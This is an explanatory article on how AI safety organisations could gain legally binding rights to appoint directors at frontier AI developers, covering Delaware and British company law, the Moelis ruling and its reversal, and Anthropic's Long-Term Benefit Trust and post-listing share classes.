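# Giving AI safety organisations the right to appoint directors of frontier AI developers

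## How directors are chosen and what an appointment right would change

A company's board of directors is the small group of people with final authority over how the company runs. An appointment right is a legally binding power to put someone on that board, rather than just suggest names that others may turn down. Investors often negotiate for one when they fund a young company. Some people who worry about the dangers of AI would like AI safety organisations to have this right too. These are bodies outside the developers whose main work is to study, test for or reduce serious risks from AI. The right would apply at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models of their time. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are examples.

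### What a board does and what it leaves to managers

Most large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law sets the basic rules for their boards. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, a short public guide to that law, lists long-term strategy and the hiring and firing of executives among the board's decisions. Directors must also try in good faith to ensure that the company has policies for obeying the law, and must monitor whether senior managers follow them. Some major transactions need the stockholders' consent as well as the board's approval. Directors act as a group, normally by majority vote at a meeting that most of them attend, so a single director cannot give orders alone.

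The power to dismiss the chief executive is the strongest of these, but it can still fail when a board uses it. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023. A staff revolt and pressure from investors brought him back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

Managers do nearly everything else, including deciding which models to train, which tests to run and how to read the results. The law lets directors rely in good faith on what officers and employees report, so most of what a board knows comes from managers. A board may never vote even on the release of a powerful new model. At OpenAI, according to Stokel-Walker, the chief executive or a stand-in decides whether a model is safe enough to release, although a committee of the foundation that controls the company can halt a release. Kevin Frazier, who directs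 a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, said he did not think he had seen any explicit rule sending such decisions to Anthropic's board.

Whose interests directors must serve depends on the type of company. In a conventional Delaware corporation, they may consider other people's interests only so far as this advances the stockholders' financial interests, as the law firm Cooley (2026) explains. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, a for-profit form that Delaware introduced in 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, their directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter (the certificate of incorporation, which founds the company and binds it and its stockholders). An informed and disinterested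 director meets this duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" the decision. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on these duties in July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court applied the lenient test and dismissed the case, which concerned a financing that would lift the investors' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Directors of a public benefit corporation therefore have ample room to put safety ahead of profit, but very little compels them to do so, which makes the choice of directors important.

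### The ordinary ways of filling a seat

Stockholders elect most directors. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* requires an annual meeting to elect them and gives each share one vote unless the charter sets another rule. The candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority, so an unopposed candidate can win with a single vote. At listed companies, the sitting board usually nominates the candidates and nobody runs against them, so the election tends to confirm the board's choice. But holders of a majority of the voting shares can ordinarily remove a director at any time without giving a reason.

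A charter can also reserve seats for the holders of one class of shares. Those holders elect their directors separately, and the other stockholders cannot vote those directors out without cause. Venture investors commonly get their seats this way, through preferred stock. A board can have directors elected by several classes. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), described Anthropic's seven seats shortly before the company listed its shares, with two filled by holders of common stock, one by holders of preferred stock, and four by a trust.

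Sitting directors can also choose new directors. When a director of an ordinary Delaware company dies or resigns, the remaining directors may fill the vacancy, but stockholders vote at a later election. A nonprofit has no stockholders, and Delaware's rules on stockholder elections do not apply to it. Many nonprofits have a self-perpetuating board, which means the sitting directors choose all their successors, indefinitely. Universities, museums and charities have long used such boards.

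### A self-perpetuating board against an outside appointment right

Pelham AI, a hypothetical frontier developer, has nine directors. If its board is self-perpetuating, those directors choose each new member. If the Dunmore Institute, a hypothetical nonprofit that tests AI models, holds an appointment right over some of the seats, Dunmore chooses who fills them, subject to any qualifications in Pelham's charter, and Pelham's directors and managers have no other say.

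The power to remove directors is separate from the power to appoint them, and different parties can hold each. On a self-perpetuating board, only the other members, or a court in extreme cases, can remove a member, which makes dismissal rare and personal. An appointing body (the organisation, trust or group that holds an appointment right) would normally want the sole power to remove its director and appoint a replacement. The campaign Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's controlling nonprofit has the sole right to appoint the company's directors but shares the right to remove them.

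Directors owe much the same legal duties of loyalty and care to the company and its stockholders, whoever chose them. In practice, they also listen to whoever decides whether they keep their seats. On a self-perpetuating board, that means their fellow directors, often including the chief executive. A director appointed by Dunmore can fall out with the chief executive and keep the seat, as long as Dunmore still supports them.

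The two arrangements differ most in how the board's membership drifts over the years. Suppose six of Pelham's nine self-perpetuating directors favour fast releases and three favour caution. Whichever director leaves, the fast-release side still has a majority of the remaining eight and can choose a replacement who agrees with it. Once the three cautious directors have retired one by one, all nine directors favour fast releases, though nobody has changed their mind. With an appointment right, Dunmore replaces each cautious director it appointed with another, as long as Dunmore itself stays cautious. But it may not stay cautious. If Dunmore's own board is self-perpetuating, it can drift in the same way, though perhaps more slowly and less visibly. Anthropic's trust is self-perpetuating too, since Anthropic states that existing trustees select new ones, in consultation with the company.

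### Appointing, nominating, vetoing, observing and advising

Companies can give an outside body a role that resembles an appointment right but carries much less power. The table shows what Dunmore would get from Pelham under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | What Dunmore can do | Who has the last word on the seat | Vote at Pelham's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment right | Put its chosen person on the board | Dunmore | Yes |
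| Right to nominate | Put forward a name | Pelham's stockholders or directors | Only if they accept the name |
| Veto over candidates | Refuse a name that Pelham puts forward | Pelham chooses, Dunmore can block | Yes, cast by Pelham's choice |
| Board observer's seat | Send someone to attend and speak | No director's seat changes hands | No |
| Advisory council | Give advice | No director's seat changes hands | No |

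A right to nominate works well while the two sides get on, but it fails when they quarrel, because the people who can refuse a nominee are often the people the nominee would be there to check. A veto can block an unsuitable candidate but cannot put a good one on the board. If Dunmore has only a veto, Pelham can keep offering mild, agreeable candidates until Dunmore runs out of reasons to object. Each refusal may also keep the incumbent in place, because a Delaware director who neither resigns nor is removed stays until a successor takes over.

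Observers are most like directors in the information they receive. According to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2019), an observer may usually attend meetings, receive the board's papers and join the discussion, but not vote. The contract often limits this access. *The Board Observer*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that companies frequently withhold legally privileged papers, trade secrets and other sensitive material, particularly where the observer or the investor they represent may be a competitor. For Dunmore, this could well include the test results of an unreleased model. A director has a much stronger right to information. Under the Delaware Code, any director may examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the job, and if the company refuses, it has to prove in court that the purpose is improper.

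Business Law Today's *Considerations in Drafting Board Observer Arrangements* (2014) also notes that neither observers nor board advisers owe the fiduciary duties of care and loyalty that elected directors owe. In 2019, a US appeals court held by two to one that a non-voting observer is neither a director nor someone who performs similar functions, according to the law firm Troutman (2019). Under British law, however, an observer with extremely pervasive influence could face liability as a "shadow director", according to a post from the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2024). Observers in the US are freer than directors to speak for whoever sent them, which gives the company another reason to be careful about what it shares with them.

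An advisory council has the least power. Axon, which makes the Taser stun gun, had one for the ethics of AI in policing. In June 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the council. Nine of its members resigned in response, as there was little else they could do.

### Who the AI safety organisations are, and why they might choose directors

AI safety organisations do quite different kinds of work. Evaluators such as METR test models for dangerous abilities, often with access that a developer has granted. Research nonprofits such as the Alignment Research Center look for ways to make AI systems behave as people intend. Campaign groups press for laws; ControlAI, for instance, wants national regulators with the power to license frontier developers. Governments have their own institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center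 for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Department of Commerce. Funders with a strong interest in safety, such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), pay for much of the nonprofits' work. A testing laboratory knows a lot about models but perhaps little about running a company. A government institute answers to ministers, who may have their own plans for AI.

One reason to give AI safety organisations board seats is that outsiders currently have little power over developers. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe that the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop are held by different people. At most laboratories, they write, an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything". Managers and investors gain from moving fast, and each developer fears that its rivals will overtake it if it pauses. Directors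 chosen by an AI safety organisation would be appointed by people who do not share in those gains, and with enough seats they could dismiss a chief executive who ignored a serious warning.

The main objection is that an appointment right gives great power to a few people whom the public did not elect and who lose no money if they judge badly. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that selecting the five people who are to serve as Anthropic's trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The risk extends well beyond safety, since directors also vote on financing, acquisitions and executive pay.

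Neither of the two leading real cases gives the right to appoint directors to an existing AI safety organisation. Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust for this purpose, and the trust can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit from which OpenAI grew, appoints every director of the operating company, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. After reading Anthropic's stock-market filing, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

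People from AI safety organisations already join these boards by invitation. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its own board, with a non-voting observer's seat at the operating company. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center and advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he now stays out of all matters concerning OpenAI. The foundation chose him, and neither of the other two bodies had a right to appoint him or can name his successor.

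## The legal instruments that can carry the right

The Dunmore Institute could hold its right to appoint Pelham's directors through a share, a contract, control over stockholders' votes, a loan, or membership of a nonprofit parent. Delaware law allows all of these, but they bind different people, and Dunmore's remedy if Pelham backs out could range from a court order to almost nothing.

### Why the holder normally needs a share

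In a Delaware company with stock, the right to vote for directors comes with the shares. Section 141(d) of the Delaware Code lets a charter reserve board seats for one class of stock, but it has no matching provision for an outsider who holds no stock. Pelham could not solve this by naming Dunmore's people as directors in its charter. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, the main recent opinion on contractual control of boards, Laster (2024) writes that a Delaware court ruled in 2000 that a charter may not name directors in advance or give them permanent tenure.

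The usual instrument is a special share, a class of stock, often just one share, created to carry a particular power. Under section 151, in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter V. Stock and Dividends*, a class may have whatever voting powers the charter gives it, "full or limited". Dunmore's share could therefore carry the right to elect three directors and no other power. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld a share of this kind in *Lehrman v. Cohen* (1966), even though it paid no dividends and voting was its only real function. Two families owned the supermarket company Giant Food and each elected two directors, while the company's lawyer held the single share that elected a fifth to break ties.

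Pelham's board could create the share by proposing a charter amendment, which the holders of a majority of the voting stock would have to approve. If the charter already lets the board issue preferred stock on terms of its own choosing (lawyers call this "blank cheque" authority), the directors could create the share without a stockholder vote. They would file a certificate of designations with the state, and the certificate would become part of the charter. Dunmore need not pay much for the share. The directors may accept cash, property or "any benefit to the corporation", and their judgement of the value of what they accept is final unless there is actual fraud.

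A charter may also make the share's powers depend on outside facts, including a decision by any person or body, as long as it explains clearly how those facts affect the powers. Pelham's charter could give Dunmore one seat now and three once a government laboratory finds that Pelham's models can help someone build a biological weapon. It could also give Dunmore's directors more than one vote each.

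If Pelham refused to seat a director whom Dunmore had elected, Dunmore could ask the Court of Chancery to decide who holds the seat. Section 225 of the Delaware Code gives any stockholder this right without having to show a financial loss. That suits a nonprofit, which would seldom have such a loss. Both of the main working cases use shares. The OpenAI Foundation holds Class N stock, and Anthropic's trust holds Class T stock. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the Class T stock, describe its financial claim as very small in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

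### Contracts with the company, and the Moelis case

A stockholder agreement here means a contract between a company and one or more of its stockholders. It binds the company, and the stockholders who signed it can enforce it. Founders and private equity firms often use one to keep board seats after a company goes public. A long lawsuit over the investment bank Moelis & Company tested how much control such a contract can give.

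Ken Moelis founded the investment bank Moelis & Company in 2007 and took it public in April 2014. The day before trading began, the company signed an agreement with him and three entities he controlled. The board needed his written consent for eighteen kinds of action, including borrowing more than $20 million, adopting the annual budget, and appointing or removing senior officers. The board could not exceed eleven members without his agreement, and he could choose candidates for a majority of the seats. The company had to nominate his candidates, recommend them to stockholders, make reasonable efforts to get them elected, and replace any who left with another of his choices. Every committee had to include directors he had chosen, in proportion to their share of the board.

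A pension fund shareholder sued in March 2023, and in February 2024 Laster, a judge of the Court of Chancery, struck down most of the agreement. Section 141(a) puts the board in charge of the company unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise, and these terms were not in the charter. The company argued that every contract limits a board, as when an exclusive supply deal stops it from buying elsewhere or a loan agreement treats a dividend as a default. Laster answered that courts can distinguish commercial contracts from those about a company's internal government. He applied a test from a 1956 case to the latter, asking whether the contract takes away "in a very substantial way" the directors' duty to use their own best judgement.

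The eighteen consent rights failed this test as a group. So did the promises to recommend Moelis's candidates, to refill his seats with his own choices, to cap the size of the board, and to share out committee places. Three promises survived: to let Moelis name candidates, to put them forward, and to help them get elected. Those promises would give a body like Dunmore a right to nominate. Laster added that Moelis could have had most of what he wanted through the charter, perhaps with "a single golden share".

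Neff, Gerber and colleagues write in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling* that the ruling cast doubt on thousands of stockholder agreements. Within five months, the Delaware General Assembly responded with *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024), which added section 122(18), effective that August. Despite section 141(a), a company may now sign contracts with current or prospective stockholders in which it restricts its own actions, agrees to get someone's approval before acting, or promises that its directors will do particular things. The section covered existing contracts but not pending lawsuits, so the Moelis appeal went ahead under the old law.

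The Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's judgment on January 20, 2026, in an opinion by Justice Gary Traynor (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). It held that the pension fund had sued too late. The defence of laches protects a defendant against someone who waits unreasonably long to sue. It can save a voidable contract, which stands until somebody successfully challenges it, but not a void one, which never had any legal effect. To decide which kind this was, the court asked whether the company could have reached the same result by any lawful means, rather than whether the means it chose were lawful (O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026), in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund*). Since the terms could have gone into the charter, the agreement was only voidable. The fund's claim arose when the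 parties signed in 2014, and the court found that almost nine years was too long to wait.

Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court did not decide whether the terms were valid or address the substance of section 122(18). The court therefore reversed Laster's judgment without refuting his reasoning about section 141(a). For contracts with stockholders, the new section 122(18) now largely replaces that reasoning.

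Dunmore could use section 122(18) of the Delaware Code (*Subchapter II. Powers*) only if it were a stockholder or about to become one. The section sets no minimum holding, so one ordinary share should be enough. Dunmore would also have to give Pelham something in return for its promises. Pelham could then promise to nominate Dunmore's candidates, recommend them, and fill any vacancy with Dunmore's next choice.

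Such a promise would still be weaker than a special share. The other stockholders, who did not sign, could vote Dunmore's candidates down. The charter would override the contract where they conflicted. According to the Delaware General Assembly's official synopsis, the section authorises remedies only against the company, not its directors, and the directors keep their fiduciary duties when deciding whether to honour the contract. A court might award damages, but Dunmore would struggle to show it had lost any money.

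If Dunmore held no stock, Pelham could still sign a contract with it under section 122(13), the general power to make contracts. The synopsis expressly leaves that option open. But section 122(13) does not override section 141(a), so a stockholder could try to challenge the contract using Laster's 2024 reasoning. A contract with a complete outsider is therefore the least legally secure version.

Even a valid agreement may be weakened by a later settlement. The founders of Goosehead Insurance had a contractual right to designate nominees for a majority of its board, and a stockholder sued over it in 2022. Under the settlement approved in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc* (Laster, 2026), the founders keep that right, but other stockholders may nominate rival candidates. The directors need not support the founders' nominees if they reasonably decide that their fiduciary duties require them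 to refuse.

### Votes borrowed from stockholders

Dunmore could also make an agreement with Pelham's shareholders instead of with Pelham. Suppose investors with 60% of Pelham's votes promise in a voting agreement to vote for Dunmore's three candidates each year. Section 218(c) of the Delaware Code covers written voting agreements between two or more stockholders, so Dunmore would do best to own a share and sign the agreement itself. Otherwise it might have to rely on one investor to sue another. The agreement binds those investors but not Pelham. If Pelham doubled its share count by selling stock to new investors, the 60% would become 30%. An investor could also sell its shares to a buyer who hadn't signed the agreement.

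A proxy authorises Dunmore to cast a stockholder's votes. It lapses after three years unless it provides for a longer period, and the stockholder can normally withdraw it. A proxy is irrevocable only if it states that it is and its holder has a legally sufficient interest in the stock or the company. A lender or a buyer of the shares may well have such an interest. It is doubtful whether a charity's concern for safety would count, and the question would probably arise during a dispute.

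A voting trust binds stockholders more firmly than a voting agreement. Stockholders transfer their shares to a trustee, which votes them for as long as the trust agreement provides. Because the trustee holds the shares in its own name, the former owners cannot simply take back their votes at the next election. The company must receive a copy of the agreement, and any stockholder may read it. If Pelham's founder put 55% of the votes into a trust with Dunmore as trustee, Dunmore could fill every seat those votes control, unless the agreement limited it to three. However, it is difficult to find people who will hand over that many votes. New shares would also dilute a voting trust, as they would a voting agreement, and the parties can amend the trust's terms in writing.

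### Loans and nonprofit memberships

Delaware offers one way to give a vote to someone who owns no stock. Under section 221, a charter may let holders of bonds or other debts vote on the company's affairs and inspect its books, much as stockholders do. Dunmore could lend Pelham $1,000 in return for a note that carries the right to elect three directors. Because the right is in the charter, it binds the company and all its stockholders, and the charter can treat the note as stock wherever the law requires a stockholder vote. But the right would last only as long as the debt. If the terms allowed early repayment, Pelham could get rid of Dunmore's directors by repaying the $1,000 plus interest.

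If a nonprofit controls the developer, membership in that nonprofit can carry the right. A Delaware nonprofit can have members who elect its board, normally with one vote each. If Dunmore were the sole member of Pelham's nonprofit parent, it would choose the parent's directors, and they would choose Pelham's. Pelham's investors would not have to vote. If the parent failed to hold its election, Dunmore could ask the Court of Chancery to order one.

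A serious weakness of this arrangement is that the parent's directors could vote to abolish the membership that elected them. Under section 242, in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VIII. Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation*, a majority of a nonprofit's directors can amend its charter without the members' approval unless the charter requires it. Dunmore would need to get that requirement into the parent's charter at the start.

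### What the charter clause would have to say

Under the Delaware Code, a charter that creates several classes of stock must set out the powers of each. The clause for a special share that elects three of Pelham's nine directors would have to cover at least the matters below. The wording is a plain version of what lawyers would draft.

| Matter | What the clause says | What could go wrong without it |
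|---|---|---|
| Seats | The board has nine directors. The holder of the special share alone elects three. | If only the bylaws set the number, Pelham could enlarge the board without amending the charter and outnumber the three. |
| Removal | Only the holder may remove these three directors without cause. | Section 141(k) already gives this rule, but stating it avoids an argument later. |
| Vacancies | If one of the three seats falls empty, only the holder may fill it. | By default, the two remaining appointed directors could choose the third without asking Dunmore. |
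| Transfer | Only the Dunmore Institute, or a successor that meets stated conditions, may use the share's powers. Pelham may not buy the share back. | A rival developer or Pelham's chief executive could acquire the share. |
| Amendment and merger | No charter amendment or merger may weaken these rights unless the holder votes for it. | Pelham could remove the rights through a merger. |
| Side agreements | Pelham may not give anyone else a contractual veto over the board's size or the dismissal of the chief executive. | A contract under section 122(18) could leave the three directors with little to decide. |

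Section 242 automatically gives each class of stock its own vote on any charter amendment that would harm the class's powers or special rights, so Dunmore, as the only holder, could block such an amendment. Delaware changed section 242 in August 2026, but the change concerns votes on the number of authorised shares, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026), and does not affect this rule. However, the class vote may not cover an increase in the board's size. Pelham could argue that adding six seats does not reduce the share's power, since Dunmore would still elect three directors. Requiring Dunmore's consent to any change in the board's size would remove this doubt.

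Mergers need separate wording because companies have used them to remove rights that they could not remove by amendment. In two cases that Laster contrasts, Delaware's Supreme Court stopped a company from amending its charter to cancel dividends it owed to preferred stockholders, but four years later let another company do much the same through a merger. A well-drafted class vote on mergers closes this gap. Laster warned that it is unclear whether a charter could also require a board to get a stockholder's approval before proposing a merger. A vote after the board has acted would therefore be safer for Dunmore.

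### Listed companies, subsidiaries and founders

A special share is easiest to create while a company is private. Once its common stock trades on an exchange, the company must follow the exchange's rules as well as Delaware's. Nasdaq's Rule 5640 and the nearly identical section 313 of the NYSE's Listed Company Manual prohibit a listed company from disparately reducing or restricting the voting rights of its existing common stockholders through any corporate action or share issue. Issuing new shares with extra votes is a standard example of a prohibited action. If Pelham were listed and sold Dunmore a $1 share that elects three of its nine directors, the public stockholders would elect six directors instead of nine, and the exchange could well object. For some kinds of new security, Nasdaq also compares the holder's board seats with the holder's investment in the company. Dunmore would fall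 far short on that test, because it would have paid $1 for a third of the board.

Both exchanges generally accept unequal voting rights that a company already had when it listed. It therefore makes sense for a company to create the share before it lists, as Anthropic did. A company that is already listed would have to consult its exchange first, and might have to settle for a contract to nominate Dunmore's candidates, which would not reduce public shareholders' voting rights.

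Exchanges also have rules on how many directors must be independent of the company, with exemptions for companies that one person or group controls. When Ken Moelis's voting power fell below 50% in 2021, his bank lost its exemption under the NYSE's rules. Moelis gave up his right to choose a majority of the directors for three years running so that the bank could comply. Dunmore's appointees would probably have less trouble qualifying as independent, as long as neither they nor Dunmore took substantial money from Pelham.

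Google DeepMind presents a different difficulty because it belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. A special share in DeepMind could let Dunmore appoint directors to its board and protect that right from amendment. But Alphabet supplies the money and computing power, and it could move the researchers and models to another company in the group, leaving Dunmore with three seats on the board of a company that no longer develops AI. To prevent this, Alphabet would have to promise to keep the work in DeepMind and leave certain decisions to DeepMind's board. A special share in Alphabet would avoid the problem, but it would also give an AI safety organisation a say in Alphabet's other businesses, such as online advertising and video.

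A founder who holds most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, can grant an appointment right more easily than anyone else. Once the board proposes the charter amendment, the founder's votes can pass it, although a listed company must still follow the exchange's rules. But the founder also elects all the other directors and can usually remove them at will, so at a company like Pelham, Dunmore's three directors would sit with six who owe their seats to the founder.

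A founder's contracts can also take decisions away from the board. Goosehead's agreement required the founders' approval to change the size of the board or to hire or dismiss the chief executive, for as long as they held 10% of the common stock. The settlement removed the requirement for hiring and dismissal, but section 122(18) now allows other companies to agree to similar terms. Dunmore could therefore appoint most of a board that still could not dismiss the founder. Such contractual rights can also continue after the founder's stake has shrunk. By the time of the 2024 ruling, Moelis owned about 6.5% of his bank's equity and held 40.4% of the votes, yet his contract still entitled him to choose a majority of the board.

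### The contrast with British law

DeepMind began as a British company, and a special share in a British company would work under different rules from one in an American company. A British company's articles of association, which serve many of the same purposes as an American charter, can let almost anyone appoint directors, including an outsider with no share. But an outsider normally cannot sue to enforce the articles, because section 33 of the Companies Act 2006 makes them binding between the company and its members (its shareholders, in most companies). In the classic case, *Eley v Positive Government Security Life Assurance* (1876), the articles named Eley as the company's solicitor, the company stopped using him, and he lost his claim because the articles gave him no contract as its solicitor. Members with 75% of the votes could also delete an outsider's appointment right from the articles.

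An AI safety organisation would therefore want a share in a British company too, or at least a separate contract with it. Even with a share, its director would be easier to remove than a Delaware director elected by a class of shareholders. Under section 168 of the same Act, members can remove any director by a simple majority vote, whatever the articles provide. Lawyers get round this by giving the special share a very large number of votes on any resolution to remove its director. The House of Lords approved this arrangement in *Bushell v Faith* in 1970.

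## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect four of Anthropic's seven directors and advise the company's leaders. But according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the company's stock-market filing expressly denies them any authority over strategy or daily management. If the company ignores their advice, the trustees' main recourse is to change the directors.

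### The 2023 design

The idea goes back to 2021, when the documents for Anthropic's Series A funding round provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee". The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic used the time to rework the legal structure and look for suitable members. When it closed its Series C round in 2023, it amended its charter to create the Class T stock and gave all of it to the trust.

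Anthropic explained its reasons when it announced the trust. Directors normally answer only to stockholders, and companies often pay them in shares, so the usual pressures all favour the stockholders' financial interests. Customers and suppliers can protect themselves by bargaining over prices and terms, but the general public has no contract with an AI developer, so it cannot charge the developer for the risks it creates. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation already allowed its directors to weigh those risks, but did not make them answerable to the people who would bear them. Anthropic wanted a majority of the board to answer both to stockholders and to trustees with no financial stake in the company.

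Anthropic meant the trust for extreme situations and did not expect the trustees to interfere in ordinary business, where it thought safety and profit mostly went together. For example, the trust could make sure that managers had good reason to check a future model for catastrophic risks, or to protect it against theft by a foreign state, rather than rush to release it before competitors.

The trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law. Its purpose, like the one in Anthropic's charter, is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. It has five voting trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They hold no equity in the company, as Anthropic (2026) repeated when the trust added a member in July. A Delaware trust institution serves as a sixth, administrative trustee, with narrow powers that keep the trust under Delaware's courts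 and law.

Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, so it lacks the beneficiaries who, in most trusts, can go to court if the trustees neglect their duties. Somebody else must therefore be able to enforce it. According to Morley and colleagues, who are Anthropic's lawyers, the trust agreement gives this power to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. The trustees might have to resist the wishes of these same parties. If the trustees became too timid, an AI safety organisation would have no obvious way to make them act.

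The Class T stock let the trust elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, and finally three, as time passed or as the company reached certain fundraising targets. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. It phased in the seats because the structure was experimental and might need correcting. It also thought that a young business works best with few people to satisfy, and that outside checks matter more as the business's effects on society grow.

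The trustees may also ask for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, although the company may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. The company must warn them before it takes certain major steps. According to loops, who read the charter in October 2026, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the shares. The right to a warning does not include a veto, so trustees who opposed a planned transfer would have to persuade their directors to vote against it, or replace those directors in time.

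### How the trust used its seats

The trust has chosen four directors so far as is publicly known. The board itself grew from five seats to seven during this period.

| Director | Joined the board | Background | Position in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | May 2024 | Chief executive of the data company Confluent | Resigned in May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | May 2025 | Co-founder of Netflix | Lead independent director |
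| Chris Liddell | February 2026 | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and a former Trump White House official | Member of the safety and risk committee |
| Vas Narasimhan | April 2026 | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | Member of the safety and risk committee |

Liddell is in the table because loops inferred by elimination that the trust had chosen him, as stockholders had elected the other three directors. Anthropic did not say who chose him. It did credit the trust with appointing Narasimhan, on April 14, 2026. His appointment, after those of Kreps, Hastings and Liddell, gave the trust's directors a majority for the first time.

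Critics thought the trust was slow to use its power. It took about a year to appoint its first director, another year to appoint its second, and almost three years in total to reach a majority. This was within the four years Anthropic had promised, but for most of that time the directors chosen by stockholders could outvote the trust's. Some commentators also found it odd that the company kept linking to its 2023 announcement, which describes the majority as still to come.

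The trust's majority lasted less than six weeks. Kreps resigned on May 22, leaving the board with three directors from the trust and three elected by stockholders. The reason was probably a conflict of interest, loops suggests. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive broke tied votes if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. Dario Amodei would therefore normally have had the deciding vote if the board had split evenly over a dangerous model that summer.

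The trust could have restored its majority at any time by naming a fourth director. loops urged it to do so in early October, but the seat was still empty on October 27, more than five months after Kreps left. Finding a qualified person without conflicts may well take months, especially for a company about to list its shares. The delay still mattered, because it left the trust without the majority of board votes it was entitled to.

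### The trustees

The first five trustees were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute; Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, a global health charity; Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center; and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures, a charity that supported effective altruism projects. Only Shah is still a trustee. Christiano left in 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute.

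By late October 2026 the trust had four members and one vacancy.

| Trustee | Joined | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | 2023 | Runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; former managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell |
| Richard Fontaine | June 2025 | Runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank |
| Ben Bernanke | July 2026 | Former chair of the Federal Reserve and Nobel laureate in economics |
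| Christopher Stubbs | October 2026 | Harvard physicist who advises the US government on defence and technology |

The vacancy dates from August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The remaining trustees will choose his replacement.

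### The shares after the listing

Anthropic filed its plans for a public listing on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The shares opened 34% above the offer price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). They gave investors almost no say over the board, but this evidently did not deter buyers.

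Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the October filing, sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote per share on general matters, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
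| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of three directors | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | The election and removal of four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Class T and Class F carry different voting powers, so their percentages cannot be added together. Class T lets the trust elect four directors but gives it no vote on other stockholder business. Class F lets the founders decide most of that business and elect the other three directors. Investors no longer have a board seat reserved for them. Anthropic had created a seat in 2023 for its newer investors to fill, and Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital held the preferred stockholders' seat before the listing.

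*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that issuing more stock cannot dilute the founders' share, which keeps its 50.1% even if the founders sell or give away nearly all their other shares. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at Anthropic for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

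According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once the founders' share has gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Public stockholders will then have real influence over the seats the trust does not control, but will not be able to replace all those directors in one year. The trust should keep its four seats throughout, so Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

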